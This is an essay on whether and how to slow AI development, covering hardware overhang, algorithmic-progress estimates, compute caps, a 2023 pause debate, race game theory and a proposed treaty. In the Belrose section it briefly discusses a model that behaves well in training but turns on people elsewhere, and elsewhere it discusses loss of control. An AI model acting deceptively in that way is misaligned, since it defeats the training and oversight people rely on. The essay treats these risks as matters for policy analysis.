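*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, an investigation from 2023, covers several hundred graphs of technological progress. It describes only one case in which a pause with an outside cause led to faster growth. Land speed records stopped improving in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers kept developing engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a car with a jet engine broke the record. Record speeds then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend.

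Progress in optical cable capacity paused for a technical reason, as the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, though on a graph the pause and full recovery look even more like overhang. The end of Prohibition in the United States is another possible case, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

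Jumps in progress after a ban ends are rare, plausibly because governments seldom lift a ban completely, and because investors and skilled workers leave a field that might be banned again. A pause can also slow progress in the technology's inputs. Racing drivers buy almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a long training freeze might reduce chip makers' income and slow their progress.

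The hard drive market is a useful test of what happens when hardware stalls. Prices had been halving every year until 2011, when floods in Thailand hit a region that made a quarter of the world's drives. Gwern expected prices to resume their old rate of decline without making up the lost ground, but even this was too optimistic. By August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes instead of the predicted 79. Mergers that had left just three manufacturers also contributed, but nothing suggests that these companies had been saving up improvements.

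AI may differ from technologies that were paused in the past. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is the best reason to discount the historical record, since nobody has paused a technology whose main input was improving so quickly.

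Better methods can also make old hardware much more useful, as chess shows. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays equally well on a 1994 personal computer. Stockfish was not available in 1994, so the example shows what researchers can eventually discover, but it doesn't show how fast a field advances after a freeze.

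Some people cite hardware overhang as a reason to race ahead, so that the smartest AI always needs most of the world's hardware and change stays gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument because intelligence probably has thresholds. Human brains evolved gradually from chimpanzee-like brains, yet humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all. If that is right, increasing computation steadily would not guarantee steady gains in what AI can do.

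The evidence suggests that a chip freeze would mostly cause a lasting delay. A training freeze carries a greater risk of a jump in AI capabilities afterwards, particularly if companies keep building data centres and expect the freeze to end on a fixed date.

### How much progress would be left?

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, so each year AI needs about a third as much computation for the same result. The estimate is based on the cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two similar estimates: a halving of the computation needed for training every eight months, and Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year.

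If training computation grows fivefold a year and each unit becomes three times as useful, effective computation grows 15-fold a year. If training computation stopped growing, effective computation would still grow threefold. AI tends to improve by similar amounts each time effective computation is multiplied by the same number, so the two growth rates should be compared using logarithms. Log 3 divided by log 15 is 0.41, so AI would advance at 41 per cent of its present pace, and progress that now takes a year would take about two and a half years.

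If chips alone stopped improving, the effect would be much smaller. Better chips account for a factor of 1.49 in the fivefold growth, and the remaining factor of about 3.4 comes mainly from companies spending more. As long as spending kept growing as it does now, AI would keep about 85 per cent of its present pace.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher but very uncertain estimate of software progress, which includes better training data as well as better algorithms. The best guess is tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. The table applies the same calculation to these figures.

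| Yearly gain from better software | Pace left if training computation stops growing | Pace left if chips stop improving but other growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 83% |
| 3× | 41% | 85% |
| 10× | 59% | 90% |
| 50× | 71% | 93% |

The figures in the last column cannot hold for long. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and has reached almost $40 billion a year. Three more years at that rate would take it past $2.5 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that other users still have most of the existing chips, so leading companies can also take a larger share of them. Both sources of growth will eventually run out, and AI will then depend more heavily on better chips.

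### Better methods need computation too

The calculation assumes that software would improve just as quickly without more computation, but it would probably improve more slowly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements from small language models one at a time. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in small models, and the researchers judged that the untested ones would add less than another tenfold.

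Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. A transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ training operations, and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the progress that seemed to come steadily from new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas working better on larger computers.

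Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites results from Gundlach and colleagues that imply a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in computation, but only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Without that growth, efficiency would have risen about 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. At that rate, freezing training computation would leave only about 23 per cent of the present pace. Even this may be too high, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

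The true figure may be higher. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and they extrapolated the results to models that use 100,000 times as many. They also left out most gains from better data and from the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. Better data may explain that improvement.

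In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimated how much computation their inventors had used. He concluded that limits on computation alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The Chinese company DeepSeek lends this some support, because it built strong models with limited hardware. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. Researchers can apparently find good ideas on modest hardware, but they need much more hardware to get the full benefit.

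Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a still closer link between computation and AI progress. They forecast AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, both training and the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms depend on computation, so halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon. If computation stopped growing, progress would gradually fade instead of settling at 41 per cent of its old pace.

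They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in computation slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can complete them 80 per cent of the time is delayed by seven years. AI has since improved faster than the trend they used, so these dates are already outdated, but the forecast shows how a slowdown that nobody imposed could delay AI by years.

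Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models and found a fairly good fit, but they did not consider the results decisive. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do the research themselves and find better methods without more computation. If they can, a hardware freeze would delay AI much less. Epoch AI considers this plausible but uncertain.

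Forethought concludes from the link between methods and scale that a cap on training runs would work better than the usual estimates suggest, because fewer improvements would get around it. By the same reasoning, a plan to keep increasing computation while slowing algorithmic research would work worse. *AI 2040*, for instance, proposes that training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. With that much computation, even a badly built version of an important new method might show the method's advantage.

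### Chips are easier to watch than ideas

The practical case for restricting hardware is that chips are hard to make and hard to hide. The writer Berglas, whom gwern quotes, proposed banning the production of faster computer chips. He argued that once AI was close, a small team of programmers anywhere could finish the work, but nobody could make advanced chips in a garage. He compared chips to nuclear fuel, which governments control because making it is much harder than assembling a simple bomb. Berglas later decided that restricting hardware could not work.

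But governments can monitor chips without slowing their improvement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty under which inspectors would track AI chips and enforce a limit on training. They think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, a few suppliers control their production, and developers need thousands of them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

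Improving chips would gradually undermine this system. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, a $500,000 cluster will cost about $225,000 after two years and about $9,000 after ten. Inspectors would then have to look for equipment that many households could afford, and better algorithms would make each hidden cluster more dangerous. This is the strongest practical reason to slow hardware as well as training, but it applies mainly to delays of a decade or more. Inspectors could probably cope with improving chips during a pause of a year or two.

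Slowing all chips would mostly harm people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Medical researchers, for example, use fast computers to look for drugs and detect disease. Gwern expected restrictions on chip factories to keep processors expensive, which would hurt poorer countries most. Cheaper chips let more people there buy phones and computers, and they help the economy grow.

A freeze would also stop new computers from becoming more energy-efficient. According to *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024), the number of computations a computer can do with a given amount of electricity doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. At that rate, after a five-year freeze, new computers would need about 4.5 times as much electricity for the same work as they would have without it. Total electricity use could still fall if companies built fewer data centres because computing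 stayed expensive.

A government could avoid some of this harm by restricting only the most powerful AI chips. Phones and ordinary computers could then keep improving, but the restriction would still hold back biologists and roboticists who use AI chips. A limit on the largest training runs would affect almost none of them, so it is the better tool for a short delay.

### Slower chips for other reasons

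Some people would welcome slower chips even if AI posed no danger. Burns wants governments to limit how densely manufacturers pack transistors. Tightly packed transistors produce heat that cannot easily escape, so computers need fans, copper pipes and liquid cooling, and governments face demands to rebuild power grids for huge data centres. Burns thinks a limit would save energy, reduce costs and let new companies into a market that a few large manufacturers dominate. He wants "computational sufficiency", which means only as much computing power as society needs.

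The energy argument is doubtful, because past efficiency gains came largely from packing transistors more closely. Burns acknowledges this but calls it a coincidence, and believes that engineers aiming directly to save energy would have found other methods. He may be right, but he does not estimate how much energy those methods would save. His argument about competition is stronger, since far more companies could afford to make chips if they did not need the most advanced factories.

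An older argument for slowing chip progress is that computers would last longer. *Be Absolute For Death*, an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, was written when some engineers expected Moore's law to fail around 2008 or 2010. It compares a school textbook that lasts ten years and a desk that lasts 25 with a computer that is scrap after three. If computers also lasted 25 years, schools could afford one for every child, and programmers would have a reason to write software that lasts. Manufacturers could provide some of these benefits without slowing chip progress, by making computers easier to repair and supporting old models for longer.

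Neither proposal would necessarily slow AI much. AI developers already divide their work among many thousands of chips, so if chips improved more slowly, developers could buy more of them, as long as they could pay for the chips and the electricity.

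## Could an attempt to slow progress make matters worse?

An attempt to delay a technology could make matters worse, because it can also change who builds the technology, how openly they work and how their rivals behave. Models of the best launch date leave this out because they assume that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has that much control, and that some ways of seeking a better date could lead to a much worse one.

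Suppose a well-run pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 15. If there is a one-in-three chance that the pause goes wrong and raises the risk to 30 per cent, the expected risk is 20 per cent, the same as without a pause. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument for a well-run pause and still oppose an actual bill to impose one.

Export controls on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to dismiss workers probably all slow AI a little, though governments adopt or reject them mainly for other reasons. An estimate of the best launch date can help a government decide whether to count the delay for or against the policy.

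### The 2023 debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, held a debate on pausing AI. The announcement, *Should we push for a pause on the development of AI?* (2023), listed participants from safety organisations and universities, and an anonymous researcher from a major AI laboratory. David Manheim wanted many countries and companies to agree to pause large training runs. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported this and agreed that it could not wait.

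Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argued that pausing AI development would probably make matters worse. She distinguished an ideal pause from the kind that real governments would probably adopt, which she expected to leave out some countries and let hardware research continue. She argued that such a pause would push research towards less careful developers, create an overhang, and confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought safety research would then suffer as it had before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory, much of which she considered useless or misleading.

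Belrose was also optimistic about safety. Developers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which parents cannot do with a child's brain. She thought training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because the plan would not help the model earn good ratings. A commenter replied that a model might learn to behave well in training and still turn on people elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, even though developers can read all its numbers.

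How much risk of backfire is acceptable depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is fairly easy, a pause gains little, and a small chance of harm is enough to reject it. Someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous could accept most of Belrose's predictions about governments and still want to try a pause.

In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader defended a national pause as a stopgap that would allow time for stronger international rules. Belrose answered that calling it a stopgap did not make those rules more likely. She also opposed a global pause, fearing that the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Governments did not impose a pause, so her predictions remain untested.

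### Work moves to less careful developers

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that research continues in secret or in less cooperative countries. Another is that a government bans civilian development but exempts national security. AI research would then move into the military, where it might focus more on weapons, face less democratic oversight and make a coup easier. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad and the least cautious researchers to work remotely for foreign companies.

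The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that developers who carry on may not advance much without the leaders. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by using algorithms discovered in the United States. If American companies slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy.

Recent restrictions on Chinese AI companies may provide a test of Belrose's fear. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as companies face export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the gap widens mainly because these companies lose access to American models, a US pause would slow them too, but if they keep up without that access, Belrose's fear is more justified.

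### A pause comes too early

If people see no benefit from an early pause, they may refuse a later one that would do more good. They may also refuse it if they have ignored earlier warnings and no catastrophe followed. Governments could respond to calls for a pause with rules that create paperwork and slow useful products without making anyone safer. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparing to pace AI, but leaves open whether pacing would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulate badly. It therefore recommends targeting only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

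Waiting to slow AI down is also risky. The AI Futures Project wants an aggressive slowdown to begin roughly when AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, however, AI may have passed a more dangerous one. The members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but they all want to try a moderate slowdown now so that regulators can learn how to do it.

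The open letter of 2023 is some evidence against the fear that attempts to slow AI will lose credibility if no catastrophe occurs. Laboratories ignored the letter and none followed, yet by 2026 several industry leaders were asking for slower development. But a real pause, unlike the ignored letter, would cost companies and customers money. A trial pause would reveal more about whether people tolerate that cost and whether safety researchers use the time well.

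### Enforcement concentrates power

A short pause requires inspectors at large data centres. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take only 10²² in about four years, so a long pause would also require governments to monitor ever smaller computers or restrict research into better algorithms. Bostrom warns that the measures needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

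Scher and colleagues reply that racing concentrates power even more. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they think one to ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among several countries.

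This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is decades away, governments would gain intrusive powers long before they needed them. Engineers could provide useful evidence by testing whether inspectors can verify what a data centre is doing without reading its customers' data. The form of the rules also matters. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power applies equally to every company, while an official who judges each company's safety could use that authority to punish a company the government dislikes.

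### A temporary halt becomes permanent

Bostrom also fears that governments could extend a brief moratorium again and again until it becomes a ban. He compares this to a person who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50 per cent a minute to explain the hesitation. Leaders might similarly approve a launch in principle, decide "not today" when the date arrives, and do the same at every later date. Even if nobody is inconsistent, each generation of leaders may choose to wait if those in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from a few more decades of delay.

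Some past moratoriums have been temporary, and others have led to lasting restrictions. After Asilomar, biologists resumed their recombinant DNA experiments. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its plans to keep nuclear plants running longer, and it eventually closed them all. Bans on human cloning have also lasted.

Belrose worried that a pause would end too suddenly, because governments would rush to lift it as other countries caught up. A country that pauses alone will face pressure to resume, but a well-enforced global agreement removes that pressure, so the pause could instead go on indefinitely. Bostrom accordingly thinks endless delay is most likely under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

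Legislators could reduce the danger by making a pause expire unless they vote to renew it. They could also decide beforehand which test results would allow work to resume. If nobody can name a result that would be good enough, people have good reason to expect a permanent ban.

### Campaigns create opponents

A campaign for a pause can do harm even if no pause follows. Bostrom worries that some campaigners could become violent, and that attitudes to AI could become too polarised for legislators to pass careful rules. AI companies might unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. Talk of AI's enormous power might also persuade governments that they must get it first. If a pause caused a recession, people might become more pessimistic and fight harder over what they had.

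But a campaign to slow progress can make milder measures look reasonable. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research, because donors and governments would see the research as a more acceptable alternative. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, notes that people who resist new housing rarely say that they oppose building. They ask for affordable homes that suit the neighbourhood and protect wildlife, which is hard to argue with. Campaigners worried about AI might likewise do better to demand proof of safety than a halt.

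Researchers could track whether supporters of different parties disagree more about AI after a campaign to slow it, and whether funding for safety research rises or falls. A rise in overall public concern would not be enough to show that the campaign had helped, since polarisation could grow at the same time.

### Who does the pausing?

The dangers also depend on who imposes the delay. Bostrom compares a pause by a leading developer, which uses up its own lead, with a government moratorium and an international agreement.

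| Form of delay | Likely maximum length | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer spends its lead | A few months at present | New state powers, a permanent ban | Ending before the safety work is done |
| A government moratorium | About a year, if foreign rivals continue | Domestic competitors overtaking a careful company | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, abuse of power, work moving abroad |
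| An international agreement | Years or decades | Foreign rivals overtaking; military projects, if there are no exemptions | Secret cheating, intrusive enforcement, a permanent ban |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive. The company needs nobody's permission to wait, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the danger is very clear, the competitor may agree to stop too. However, a short lead allows only a short pause, and Bostrom thinks it is unclear which company is ahead. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

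A government can stop all its companies at once, so a careful company does not fall behind a careless domestic competitor. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could do this today with little preparation, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A reader of its blog objected that no government has ever used the relevant laws to slow a technology, and that writing a new rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which a single judge can suspend it. If the reader is right, the government would need to start preparing well before the pause.

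Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials introduce it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against AI. In theory, governments could do better by allowing any system that meets a safety standard, but they may struggle to define the standard precisely.

An international agreement is the best option for dealing with foreign rivals but the most likely to become permanent, because a tightly enforced global ban leaves nowhere for development to continue. Bostrom also considers a narrower agreement. If the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems became possible to build, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would need much less enforcement than a long global ban, though other countries could eventually catch up.

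### Would a rival win?

Opponents of a pause most often object that a rival could carry on. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else.

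The strength of this objection depends partly on the size of the US lead over China. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up after a US halt, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Gan uses that estimate as the limit on delay. Scher and colleagues expect a US pause to gain only about six months.

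Other measures make the US lead look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A small gap in test scores can still take months to close. There are also more than two competitors to watch. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), China has dozens of strong developers and the United States has three leading ones.

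A year is long enough for some useful pauses, including many of the short ones in Bostrom's models. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Pausing might also increase the American lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to develop a powerful system, China might steal it. If they used a slowdown to improve security, they could keep later models to themselves.

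These replies do not justify a national pause of five or ten years. For a pause that long, opponents of racing need an agreement, or they must argue that losing the race would be less bad than the risk of running it. Suppose that pausing cuts the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 30. Pausing is then better unless a Chinese victory would be more than a third as bad as extinction. Someone who expects the victor to dominate the world permanently may think it would be that bad, while someone who expects the victor to gain ordinary commercial and military advantages probably will not.

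### When a state gains by stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that a country does not always do best by racing to develop AI. Many people assume that it does, even if everyone would be safer if all countries stopped. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In the game, a leading state and a trailing state each choose once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it safely wins the race and 1 − W if its rival safely wins, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If people lose control of the AI, both states get −C. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its AI is safe if it wins. A state that races is faster, but has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure loosely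 on surveys of AI researchers.

The chance of winning depends on how far ahead the leader is and how uncertain the technology is. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows what one state can expect if both states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low. Under these assumptions, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
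|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If C is 3, each state does better by doing what it expects the other to do. They call this world Trust, because the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. If C is 10, each state does better by pausing whatever the other does, a world they call Safe Harmony.

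The first change comes when C reaches about 1.6, and the second when it reaches about 8.9. A mutual pause can therefore survive if each state thinks the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also makes pausing more attractive, because a state that races is less sure of winning.

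A large lead creates a different problem, because the leader can have good reason to pause and still fail to persuade its rival to do the same. If the leader would win 90 per cent of the time when both act alike, and C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader should pause but the trailing state should race. The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, while the other state has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

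The model is a good argument against the claim that a moratorium can never serve a state's own interest, but it is weaker evidence that states would accept a long ban. When both states pause in the game, one still builds superintelligence, with no risk. This is closer to careful development than to a ban, under which neither state would build it.

The model also uses a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. A government that thinks racing is almost safe must therefore expect to gain almost nothing from it. Real governments may think racing is both safe and decisive, in which case they would race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the assumption that each state moves only once. They expect that with more states, pausing would be less attractive.

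They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that several of those countries have set up. But a government can sign a declaration or set up an institute without giving up any lead. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* reported in September 2026 that both the United States and China had expressed concern while China was closing the gap.

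### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft plan for a long international halt in November 2025. The United States and China would lead an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think the other countries are needed because, even if the United States and China stopped, the next country might catch up within a couple of years.

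The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Some existing models exceed the upper limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models, but developers could not train new ones as large. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Members would respond to violations with sanctions first, then might disrupt a project by other means.

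Supporters of a treaty to slow AI development argue for acting early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If governments wait until one exists, they will have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. During the delay, AI that can do research could also find methods that need much less computing power, chips would spread to more places, and states might build secret facilities. Inspectors could therefore enforce the treaty more easily now than after several more years of racing.

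One objection to a halt lasting decades is that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Others would rather build defences, as people do against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect that for at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, attack will be much easier than defence. These are reasonable doubts about relying on either plan, but they do not show that a long halt would be safer, given its own dangers.

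The conditions for ending the halt are a weak point. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a safety field with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders could also require solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Each condition is sensible, but each also gives someone another reason to extend the halt. The two leading powers would have great influence over the decision, and either might prefer delay if it expected to lose the race once the halt ended.

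The AI Futures Project has proposed a halfway option that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lawfare reports that under the plan, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent so that neither feared a secret race. A target date makes endless delay less likely, but it could encourage countries to stockpile computing power for when the agreement ends.

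Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is yet worried enough to accept their treaty. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, and adding stricter rules as political support grows. They also accept that the treaty might fail after adoption. If leaders suspected that someone was building superintelligence in secret, they might have to choose between continuing the halt and building it themselves.

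## What does a case for slowing down have to prove?

Even a treaty that every country obeyed would need a justification. Someone who proposes a particular measure to slow AI, or any other technology, has to defend five premises:

1. The technology is dangerous if it keeps advancing at its present pace.
2. More time would reduce the danger.
3. That reduction is worth more than what people lose by waiting.
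4. The proposed measure would produce the delay.
5. The measure's side effects are tolerable.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the desirability premise, the claim that a slowdown would be good if someone could achieve it. All five premises together show only that the measure is better than carrying on as before. Another measure might be better still, and perhaps nobody has the right to impose this one.

### Facts and values

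Whether AI is dangerous, whether more time would help, and whether a measure would work are mainly factual questions, even if they are hard to answer. Values matter mostly when people decide how large a chance of disaster counts as dangerous.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends much more on values. Someone who counts all future generations may accept a year's delay for a tiny cut in risk, while someone who counts only living people may want a cut of nearly one percentage point for the same delay. Side effects raise questions of both fact and value. Historians can study how often governments abuse emergency powers, but they can't tell anyone how much liberty to give up for safety.

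A case for slowing down has to show that the gains outweigh the losses when they are added together, so defending each premise separately isn't enough. Suppose a two-year pause, if it works, would cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points. A legislator considers the two-year wait as bad as one extra point of risk, and the inspections as bad as another 1.5 points. The wait happens only if the pause works, but the inspections happen either way. If the pause is certain to work, its net benefit is half a point. If it has only an even chance of working, the delay is worth one point on average, which is less than the harm from the inspections. The legislator should then vote against the pause, even if their view of AI hasn't changed.

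Doubts about the premises also add up. A reader who is 80 per cent confident in each of the five, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 per cent confident that all are true. But people insure their houses against much less likely events, and the measure can still be a good bet if its benefit when all five premises are true is more than about twice its harm when any is false.

### Who has to prove it?

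In court, the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence about advanced AI is inconclusive, so each side of the debate tries to put the burden of proof on the other. Grace noticed that arguing for slower AI can feel like obstructing someone else's project, and so can seem to need more proof than working on a project of one's own.

People who presume in favour of progress argue that new technologies have usually done more good than harm and that many predictions of disaster have been wrong, so anyone who wants to hold a technology back should show why it is an exception. But the historical record can include only disasters that people survived, because nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone. Even after a thousand harmless technologies, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never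 happened, puts the chance that the next one kills everyone at about one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that means about eight million expected deaths.

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments agreed to the weak form, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They did not specify who has the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, puts that burden on whoever proposes a risky activity. Under this strong form, an AI company would have to prove its next model safe before training it.

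The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. A government could not prove that a pause would be harmless, since people might die waiting for treatments. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting it to special cases. He argued that people should guard against the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, when the worst outcome is unacceptable, and when they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Advanced AI arguably meets the first two conditions. People disagree about whether it meets the third, because someone who hopes to live for centuries cares a great deal about the gains.

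Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, proposed the proactionary principle in the mid-2000s as an alternative. He put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He also wanted decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, keep restrictions in proportion to the risk, and deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones. That last rule works badly for extinction, which remains hypothetical until it happens. The proportionality rule does allow for an unlikely but enormous harm, but a regulator who relies on it is weighing harms against benefits and no longer giving innovation special protection.

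None of these principles settles who should bear the burden of proof, because two ordinary rules conflict. The first is that people who want to force others to stop a lawful activity owe them a reason, and this applies to governments that impose a pause. The second is that people who expose others to a risk of death owe them a reason too, and some AI developers say their own work carries such a risk. Grace relies on the second rule when she writes that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world.

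She also suggests that people who haven't thought much about the question should favour slowing down by default. She argues that slowing a dangerous technology is good on most views of the world, while racing to build it is good only if an elaborate theory is correct, and terrible otherwise. Critics who expect a pause to push research towards careless developers would say the same about pausing. Still, governments can usually end a short delay that turns out badly, whereas people may be unable to switch off a superintelligence. This is a modest reason to prefer a short delay when the evidence is evenly balanced. It is weaker for a delay of decades, because many people would die before anyone could correct the mistake.

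### Is the present pace about right?

Some people think that pausing AI would be a disaster and that a government crash programme to speed it up would be reckless. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) offers a way to challenge them. They noticed that people who object to making humans more intelligent rarely want to make them less intelligent, a position which implies that human intelligence is already at the right level. Their test is to ask anyone who opposes raising a quantity whether it would be better to lower it. If the person thinks both changes would have bad consequences, they should explain why the present level is so hard to improve on. If they can't, they may have status quo bias, a preference for things as they are just because they are that way.

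Nobody chose the present pace of AI. It depends on how much investors will spend, how fast factories can make chips and what rival companies are doing. Investors think about their own returns, which don't reflect the full risk to bystanders or the full benefit to future patients. The resulting pace is very unlikely to be the best one for humanity.

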